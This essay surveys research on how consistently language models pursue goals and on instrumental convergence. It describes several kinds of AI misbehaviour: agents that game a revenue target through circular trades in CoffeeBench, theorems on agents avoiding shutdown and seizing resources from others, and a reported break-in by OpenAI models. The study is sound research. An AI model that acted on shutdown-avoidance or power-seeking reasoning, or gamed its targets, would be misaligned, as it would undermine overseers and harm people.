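Training supports the most confident prediction, but a narrow one. If a grader penalises waste, systems will tend to stop wasting effort in the situations they are trained on and in similar ones. We can check this by looking at how companies train and score their systems, without first determining the systems' goals. The prediction is less reliable for tasks less like those in training, and it doesn't cover inconsistencies that never affect the score.

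Self-repair could fix faults that training has missed, but only if the system already cares about something, notices that it is losing that thing, and can change itself. Even then, we can expect it to stop only the losses that seem large enough to matter to it, and it may do so by adding a rule instead of making its preferences consistent. Similarly, we can expect market pressure to remove only the faults that cost customers a lot or that rivals can exploit. A system that designs its successor might remove many faults at once, but it might also keep an inconsistency on purpose because every consistent alternative looks worse to it.

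The routes could also work in sequence, with training on results giving a system weak goals and the force that Grace describes then strengthening them. This is a more plausible argument for expecting consistent, goal-directed AI than one from intelligence alone. But nobody has measured how strong that force is, and training and self-repair could both stop before a system satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

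## How consistently do current AI systems pursue goals?

The arguments about training don't settle how consistent the trained systems are, and researchers have begun to measure this. Most of their experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### A car or $3,000

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order, to record how often a model chose each one.

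They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

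More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from a model that tossed a coin for each pair. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but many of their answers still didn't match their own rankings.

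The order of the options sometimes decided the answer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking "A" was how the model expressed indifference. In support, they found that utilities fitted the choices much better when the choices were averaged over the two orders.

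But GPT-4o may instead have had a preferential gap. If it were indifferent at $3,000, adding $100 should make it choose the money whichever option was listed first. If it still answered "A" both times, that would suggest a preferential gap, like that of the woman choosing between the egg and the album. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was indifferent or had a gap.

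*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 24 models could decline to choose by answering that they had no preference or that it depended. When the questions asked about preferences directly, the share of such answers ranged across models from 48.2 to 100 per cent. This undermines the inference that models that answer decisively have complete preferences, although an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid sure losses.

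*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but adding a neutral option changed this result too. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it valued lives equally regardless of nationality on a five-point scale that included one. The neutral answer isn't necessarily better evidence of the model's values, though, since training may simply have taught the model to give it.

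Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same across seven languages and changes to punctuation, labels and phrasing. But when a critic reworded the question more substantially, the model's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. A co-author of the paper replied that the new wording described different situations, and agreed that the models have no single utility function. If every substantial rewording counts as a new situation, however, a utility function fitted to one set of questions predicts little about the answers to another.

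### Better versions that lose

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stayed consistent when the outcomes changed slightly. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. A ladder about an injured animal, for instance, might run from bare survival to full recovery. Each model compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model should choose a better version over a given unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse version over that outcome.

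On average, only 59.5 per cent of the ladders' results against a given rival met this standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning before it answered, scored highest at 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They usually ranked the versions correctly, but their choices between those versions and a rival often didn't reflect that ranking.

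Some of these failures are cycles that a trader could in principle exploit. For example, a model might prefer rung 5 to rung 4, choose rung 4 over a kayak in 12 of 20 trials, and choose the kayak over rung 5 in 11 of 20. But a model also fails if it chooses one rung over the kayak 18 times and the next rung up 17 times, which isn't a cycle. And a model that always chose the kayak would pass, because its score would never fall; Opus 4.6's scores were rather flat across the rungs. The test therefore doesn't measure how much a trader could take from a model.

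Larger models may not always be more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent on life and species but 47 per cent on religion, perhaps because the texts it learned from are less consistent about religion.

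### Working for a preferred outcome

A model might rank outcomes consistently without the ranking influencing what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model in the prompt that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

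Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time. The margin of error included 50 per cent, so the preferred prize made no detectable difference. (The judges were also language models.)

The models could do better work. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, the result beat their ordinary work 76.8 per cent of the time. They also responded to some consequences. Work that would fund something harmful beat work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

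If a model wanted the preferred outcome and knew that more effort would help bring it about, holding back would defeat its own goal. But it may have doubted that the sponsor existed or that better work would win. A simpler explanation is that a model can choose an outcome in a questionnaire without having the goal of bringing it about. In that case, even perfectly consistent answers would be little evidence of how it pursues goals.

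### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Another group of researchers studied mistakes instead of preferences. The idea came from a small survey that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

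The survey's question about coherence combined two different things, whether an entity seemed to pursue a single fixed goal and whether it undermined itself. Someone with forty hobbies doesn't pursue a single goal, but she may organise her week so that none of them interferes with another.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements rather than opinions. It applies the bias-variance decomposition to repeated attempts by one model at the same task. Bias is what the model gets wrong on average, and variance is how much its attempts differ. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

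Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If a fraction *p* of the attempts pass, the model's error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Attempts passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
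| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. With several tests, it shows whether the same tests fail each time. If a model always passes one test and never passes another, its error-incoherence is zero. If it passes each of them half the time, its total error is the same but its error-incoherence is 50 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

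Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. Yet when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So reasoning for longer doesn't in itself seem to make a model erratic.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were slightly more incoherent, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks ended up closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers inferred that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to carry out long sequences of steps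 reliably.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. It makes an exception for badly chosen training objectives, which could produce consistent errors.

### Is a hot mess self-defeating?

A critic writing as RobertM disputes much of this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He points out that a model could be highly incoherent by this definition and still make hardly any errors (see the bottom row of the table). A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

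One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that coherence had a mixed relationship with size but a very robust one with length. He also argued that a wrong goal is less dangerous if it changes from one run to the next. But the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

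*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts at a question differ more from one another. A short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of four. Longer attempts would then differ more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

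For the weak rationality assumption, a more basic problem is that attempts can differ without any of them defeating itself. Two attempts to repair a program may take different approaches, and each may follow its own steadily to the end. An attempt would defeat itself if, for example, it deleted a file it needed ten steps later. One author acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single attempt fit together.

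### Portfolios, budgets and coffee

Economic tests come closer to the money pump. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models rejected dominated investments, and their preferences were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. This is better evidence for the weak rationality assumption than a fitted utility function, although the choices were simple. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

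The models did less well at ignoring irrelevant details. Moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change the strength of a model's preference between the other two. Buchanan and Foster found that this affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

A trader who chooses the order of the options might still profit. Suppose a model considers two funds equally good but values whichever is listed first 2p more. The trader lists the fund the model doesn't own first and charges a penny to switch, then reverses the order and charges a penny to switch back. The model now has its original fund and 2p less. If it favoured the first option only to break ties, it would refuse to pay the penny. Researchers could therefore test whether an order effect is harmless by charging a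 small price to switch.

Other researchers use the budget test that economists give to people. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5 in 2023, with choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The average consistency scores were above 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.881 for Dutch adults who took a similar test. But each choice involved only two goods, and the test used few budgets. Wen later found that models became much less consistent when the prompt told them to play a role such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

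Models may also be inconsistent about what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences between flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. For example, a model would be inconsistent if it estimated that a traveller would pay £300 for one flight and £250 for another, but £80, rather than £50, to switch from the second to the first. An agent that acted on the £80 estimate could waste £30 of the traveller's money. The agent would have misjudged the traveller's goals, but it would not necessarily have failed to pursue its own.

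The trades in *CoffeeBench* (2026) look much more like a money pump. Two AI agents each ran a coffee roaster and had a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that each sell the other 30 kilos of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Each would end up with the same amount of coffee and $30,000 more in recorded revenue.

When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the agents made such trades. The trades did nothing to increase profit, but a single swap was enough to meet the agents' target. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, it refused because the revenue would have no economic substance. Its explanation suggests that it also cared about not creating misleading accounts, so the target alone isn't enough to judge whether it failed to pursue its goals.

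### Right answer, wrong move

In some experiments, a model works out which action to take and then takes a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a game with several slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard method scores each machine by its average payout so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it. The model identified the machine with the highest score in 89 per cent of its written calculations. But it didn't reliably choose that machine, and it tended to stay with machines it had already tried.

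Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many such cases to a lack of ability. A model may write a correct program for a task but lose track of the details when it carries out the steps itself. If so, letting it run the program on a computer should solve the problem. A lack of ability explains the slot machine results less well, because once the model had calculated the scores correctly, it only had to pick the highest.

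*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports three occasions in a small grid world on which a model correctly stated that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. This looks like knowingly choosing the worse option, but it could also be due to chance, because the researchers had set the model to choose its tokens partly at random. A model that strongly favoured another move but gave the blocked one a 5 per cent chance at every step would still choose it about once in twenty steps. Running the test again without the randomness would show whether this was the cause. Three examples also can't show how common the problem is.

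### How to tell a lapse from a different goal

A model that seems to defeat its own goal may have been unable to do better, been thrown off by a detail of the prompt, or been pursuing something the tester didn't think of. There is good reason to say that the model acted against its own goal only if none of these explains the behaviour.

To rule out inability, a researcher needs to know how well the model could have done. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by urging the models to make an effort. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) has an agent manage a shop's stock for 26 weeks without being told when demand changes, and compares it with a reference policy that has nearly identical information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares what a model earned with what it would have earned by making the best choice given its own beliefs.

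To combine these comparisons, suppose a shop earns £5 on each item it sells, and customers want 120 items this week. The sales records support an estimate of only 110. The agent estimates 100 but orders 60.

- Perfect knowledge would have earned £600.
- The best estimate from the records would have earned £550.
- The agent's own estimate would have earned £500.
- The agent's order earned £300.

The first £50 of the shortfall was unavoidable, and the next £50 came from a poor estimate. Only the last £200 could count as self-defeat, and even that depends on the agent's goal, because it might have ordered 60 to avoid wasting food.

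Rewording the instructions, changing the order of the options and repeating the test can show whether the prompt caused the failure. An agent that orders too little only when the word "risk" appears in its instructions has a different problem from one that always orders too little. But if the rewording changes what the agent is supposed to achieve, it tests a different goal.

Researchers have more difficulty ruling out a goal they did not expect. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can appear irrational because researchers judge them by standards that differ from what training rewarded. Even a test designed to measure preferences can measure the wrong preference. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could read letters and earn coins, and acknowledges that some models may have been collecting coins without weighing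 them against the content they liked.

The best remedy is to change the suspected goal and predict how the agent will respond. If the shop's agent orders too little because it dislikes waste, it should order more once unsold food goes to a charity. If it still orders 60, the researcher can raise the profit on each item from £5 to £500 and, before the agent orders again, ask it which order would earn most. An agent that was saving effort should now order 100. An agent that knows 100 is better by its own standards, is able to order 100 and still orders 60 violates the weak rationality assumption.

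None of the experiments described here combines all these controls. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists measuring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour as an open problem for mathematicians, and wants definitions precise enough to show when a system has no goals or beliefs.

### Do the results hold for the newest models?

*Utility Engineering* tested models from 2024 and earlier, and the language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* date from 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, so a failure rate from either paper is a poor estimate for today's systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of economic tests vary with the prompt, the subject and even the model version.

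The ladder test and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment used later models, including versions of GPT-5.4. *CoffeeBench* is the only experiment described here that used models close to the newest. GPT-6 Astra's circular trades were an efficient way to reach its target, so they are evidence of skill at pursuing a badly chosen goal rather than of self-defeat.

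## Why would agents with different goals seek survival and resources?

A program whose goal is to win chess games and one whose goal is to cure a disease both need a working computer. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this kind of observation into a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. The thesis is that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is a much stronger claim than the weak rationality assumption, and whether it is true depends mostly on what agents want and what situations they are in.

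### A battery on the beach

Suppose a robot at a remote weather station wants there to be a complete record of the island's rainfall for the next ten years. A supply boat has left a spare battery on the beach. We can predict that the robot will fetch it if five premises are true:

1. The robot doesn't knowingly choose what is worse by its own standards.
2. It has an outcome goal, which is that the record should exist.
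3. The battery would help it achieve this goal.
4. Fetching the battery costs little enough that, by the robot's standards, nothing else it could do would be better.
5. The robot knows that the battery would help and what it would cost.

Only the first premise is the weak rationality assumption, which is easy to accept. If any of the others is false, the robot can leave the battery where it is without defeating its goals. A robot that wants only to read the gauge whenever a bell rings may not care whether anyone has a record next year. If its solar panel already supplies all the power it can use, the battery won't help it. If it hasn't seen the boat, it doesn't know about the battery.

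Even when the other conditions are met, the robot has reason to fetch the spare battery only if it expects to save more days of readings than it misses on the walk. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its old battery will fail and lose it 100 days of readings. The spare then saves five days of readings on average, so it is worth fetching if the walk makes the robot miss two days, but not if it makes the robot miss six.

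Bostrom moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. He argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that a superintelligent machine would face few drawbacks is assuming something about its desires. This is only partly right, since greater ability also makes many things faster and safer. For example, a robot that can fly to the beach misses fewer readings than one that has to walk, whatever else it wants.

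In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that showing AI threatens humanity requires showing that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just that they would seek some. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

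### The key to the hut

The simplest argument for keeping a resource doesn't require probabilities or a utility function. A hiker who wants a warm night has the key to a mountain hut. With the key she can sleep in the hut, and she can also do anything she could do without it, such as camping or walking back to the village. She would rather sleep in the hut than do either. If she throws the key away, her best remaining option is worse than sleeping in the hut.

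She doesn't need to know how much better the hut is. She may even have a preferential gap between camping and walking back, as long as she prefers the hut to both. Even if she isn't sure the key fits, keeping it is better in some cases and worse in none, so throwing it away is a dominated choice. But if she would never use the hut, she loses nothing by throwing the key away, and the weak rationality assumption allows it.

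Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, applies similar reasoning to survival. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which is all that an agent that no longer exists can do, but it also has other options.

The argument fails if keeping the resource has a drawback. Unlike a key, a truck needs upkeep, and Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to read. Keeping the resource may also be risky, for example if thieves are looking for people with keys. Other people may react badly too. Gallow mentions resentment, and Xenophon's soldiers were more formidable with a ravine behind them because everyone could see they could not retreat. Finally, the agent may have goals about its own actions. A monk who has vowed to own nothing breaks his vow by keeping the key, even if he never uses it.

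Agents that don't trust themselves are another exception. The sophisticated chooser in the lottery with a hundred tickets paid £100 to give up a right because it knew it would otherwise use that right.

### Three end states against one

Most real choices close off some options and open others, so the argument about the key doesn't apply to them. But we can still ask which choice is more likely to suit an agent whose goals we don't know.

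Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, and the right door leads to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three others. We draw a value for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that knows where the doors lead and wants the best end state will go right three times in four.

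A modest cost can cancel this advantage. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The left door is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the three end states on the right is worth 0.75. If going right costs *c*, the chance that it is still the better choice is

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4,

which is about one half when *c* is 0.25. Risk has a similar effect. If the right door has a probability *q* of destroying the agent, an outcome worth 0, the chance that going right is better falls to ¾(1 − *q*). With a one-in-three risk, the agent is as likely to go left as right.

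The result also depends on drawing the values independently. If the three end states on the right are so alike that the agent values them equally, the right door leads to something better only half the time. Adding a thousand more end states of the same kind wouldn't change this.

### What happens to a region nobody values

Omohundro argued informally that agents would acquire resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) proved a version of this claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model describes an agent in a universe of separate regions. In each region, the agent can spend resources and sometimes gain more. The agent aims to maximize the regions' total value at the end.

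Suppose one region is a meadow, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for the meadow a cheap lunch if it gives back everything the agent puts in and at some point produces something extra. A solar farm is an example, since it pays back the energy that went into building it. They prove three things:

- If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, at least one best plan takes resources from the meadow.
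- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the meadow.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the meadow, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the meadow.

For example, suppose the best and worst states of the meadow differ by 5 in value to the agent, and that it can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the meadow's energy. If the energy would raise this to 110, every best plan includes taking some. If it would raise it only to 103, the theorem doesn't apply and the agent may leave the meadow alone.

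Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but how much it values each 1 depends on the region. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. With enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in a region it doesn't value, except perhaps one. In a region it does value, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. If people lived in either region and liked its pattern of 0s and 1s, they would lose that pattern. An agent like this would trade with them only while it gained more from trading than from taking what they had.

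Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the designers would presumably choose the weights. If they gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it instead of out. But a high weight wouldn't protect people who want something other than 1s unless the agent also valued what they value.

The theorems assume an agent that always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. We can conclude even less from the weak rationality assumption, because it covers only plans that the agent knows to be better.

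### Shuffling the rewards

Alexander Turner and four colleagues, including Rohin Shah, proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They measure its power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

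Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards if it acted optimally, with later rewards discounted. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent.

In the two-door example, suppose the agent stays in its end state forever and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The hall behind the right door then has a power of 0.75, which is the average value of the best end state it leads to. If the left door opens onto a corridor with only one way out, the corridor has a power of 0.5.

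The main theorems hold even if the values aren't drawn independently. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the part with more options contains a copy of the smaller part. If we shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is better in at least as many of the shuffles as the other action is. In the door example, suppose the four end states are worth 9, 5, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these values, and 18 of them put the 9 behind the right door.

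"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" infers that optimal agents would tend to avoid being switched off, because a switched-off agent usually has only one state left. It also conjectures that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that the paper gives little argument for this conjecture, which is the part that matters most to other people. An agent can gain options without taking any away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend could get any pizza, so each has complete power over the order. They would have to compete for that power if they wanted different pizzas and wouldn't give way.

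### Bad choosers go the same way

An optimal agent is far more capable than the weak rationality assumption requires. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore looked at agents that choose less well. They study decision rules with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Roughly, a rule is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect its choices from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They prove that such a rule leads to outcomes in the larger set under most settings.

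One of their examples is a rule that involves no goals. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The tendency towards the larger set depends on how the rule responds to its settings and on how we count those settings, not on rationality. In the doors example, an agent that finds the best end state goes right three times in four, and so does an agent that picks one of the four end states at random. An agent that always picks the *worst* end state by its own standards violates the weak rationality assumption every time, but it also goes right three times in four, because the worst end state is as likely as the best to be in any one place.

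Saying that all these agents seek power would be misleading, because the one that picks the worst end state has no reason to give anything up to go through the right door and have more options later. The theorem predicts where most settings lead, while the five premises about the robot and its battery explain why an agent would make some effort to get there.

"Most" also refers to settings, not to the systems people build. Somebody who wants the number rule to choose A can set the number to 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to agents that learn, using the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced system, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change their priorities. If so, most rewards would produce systems that tend to seek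 power. Thorstad objects that this claim goes well beyond what they prove. Supporting it would take evidence about training.

### Three small biases

Gallow also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals but finds much less convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and randomly draws how much she values each possible world. The draws are independent, have the same average for every world, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. A world includes everything that happens, even Sia's own choices. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

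Gallow does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her present desires.

Sia's bias against chance appears only when she has three or more options. The expected value of a gamble averages the values of several possible outcomes, so it tends to be close to the middle. The value of a guaranteed outcome is more often very high or very low, so an option that guarantees its outcome is more often the best of several. In one example with three options, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the least predictable. This bias could make her less likely to improve her own intelligence, since she can't easily foresee what she would do afterwards.

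The bias towards having more choices works like the two doors. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, and each day she must either take that day's prize or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if she likes it best, so she waits four times in five. But Gallow argues that this isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

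This example relies heavily on the assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are independent. Several readers of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that an agent would normally value similar worlds similarly. If Sia wants to build a bridge, she will value being alive after one round about as much as being alive after none, so playing only adds a chance of dying.

Another reader argued that Gallow had compared the wrong things, because two complete plans may be equally likely to suit Sia even though nearly all of her best plans start in the same way. Imagine a robot on a long line of numbered squares, starting at 0, with ten turns to reach the square it likes best. It can move up to one square a turn, or use its first turn to get an engine that lets it move up to ten squares a turn. The engine increases the number of squares it can reach from 21 (−10 to 10) to 181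 (−90 to 90). If we draw the values of the squares independently, the best of the 181 is out of reach without the engine about 88 per cent of the time. Yet the robot is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans that end on different squares.

Earlier in the same exchange, Gallow said that an agent who can start by improving its technology is subject to two opposing biases. More plans begin that way, which favors improving it, but those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against it. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The number of plans easily outweighs unpredictability for the robot's engine, which works perfectly, but might not for a technology whose effects nobody can foresee. So although the result about pairs of complete plans is correct, it isn't a good reason to doubt that many agents would start by improving their position.

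### When is one position more powerful than another?

Tarsney was partly answering Gallow and Thorstad's earlier paper. He accepts that the existing theorems make narrow assumptions but thinks they contain some truth. His agents maximise expected utility and choose between positions, each of which gives them a set of lotteries to pick from. He draws their utilities at random, assuming that no outcome is favoured in advance, every pattern of utilities is possible, and no agent is indifferent to everything.

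If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first, though sometimes the extra lotteries are useless to the agent and it chooses at random. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set, because it can get a little more of whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to extending an agent's options in this way. An agent would also accept a small enough risk to get into such a position.

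But often neither position is clearly more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of one half and leave the other three at one sixth each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
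| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses to rule out its one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make its one good outcome more likely. Tarsney proves that because of cases like this, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. To predict their choices in such cases, we need to know something about their goals.

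The exception is a position that would let the agent bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly every agent would do well there, so most would want to reach it unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt meant risking or giving up a great deal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative if a future AI system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The idea may be of little use in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet life.

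### Are goals like tickets in a draw?

The theorems count goals, or ways of shuffling them, but nobody builds an AI system by shuffling goals. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffled the four values, three quarters of the arrangements would favour a crime. Nobody would conclude that he has a three-in-four chance of committing one, or even that he was lucky to end up with the values he has.

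Thorstad's other main objection is about how Turner and colleagues count states. Suppose we replace the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. If agents would go, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

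This is a strong objection to counting states, and it has the same source as the problem with end states that are too alike. But it weakens the battery argument less, because that argument doesn't rely on counting. The robot fetches the battery because doing so makes a complete record more likely. Money and electricity are useful for many goals that people might give a machine, while access to Dreamland is useful for hardly any.

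If the objection about the old lady is right, and shuffled goals can't show that an AI system will be dangerous, we need evidence about the goals that training produces. Anyone who thinks those goals will be harmless needs that evidence too. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. He takes this as evidence that language models don't pursue a badly worded goal at any cost.

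One conversation is weak evidence, since a model's answers may not match what it does during a long task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were much more capable than GPT-4o, and they were acting rather than answering questions. Still, Thorstad is right that a slight fault in a system's goals wouldn't make it a threat to humanity. A machine that valued green tea a little too highly wouldn't overthrow anyone to get more of it, even though it would be misaligned, meaning that it has goals people don't want it to have.

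### A trader that keeps to the law

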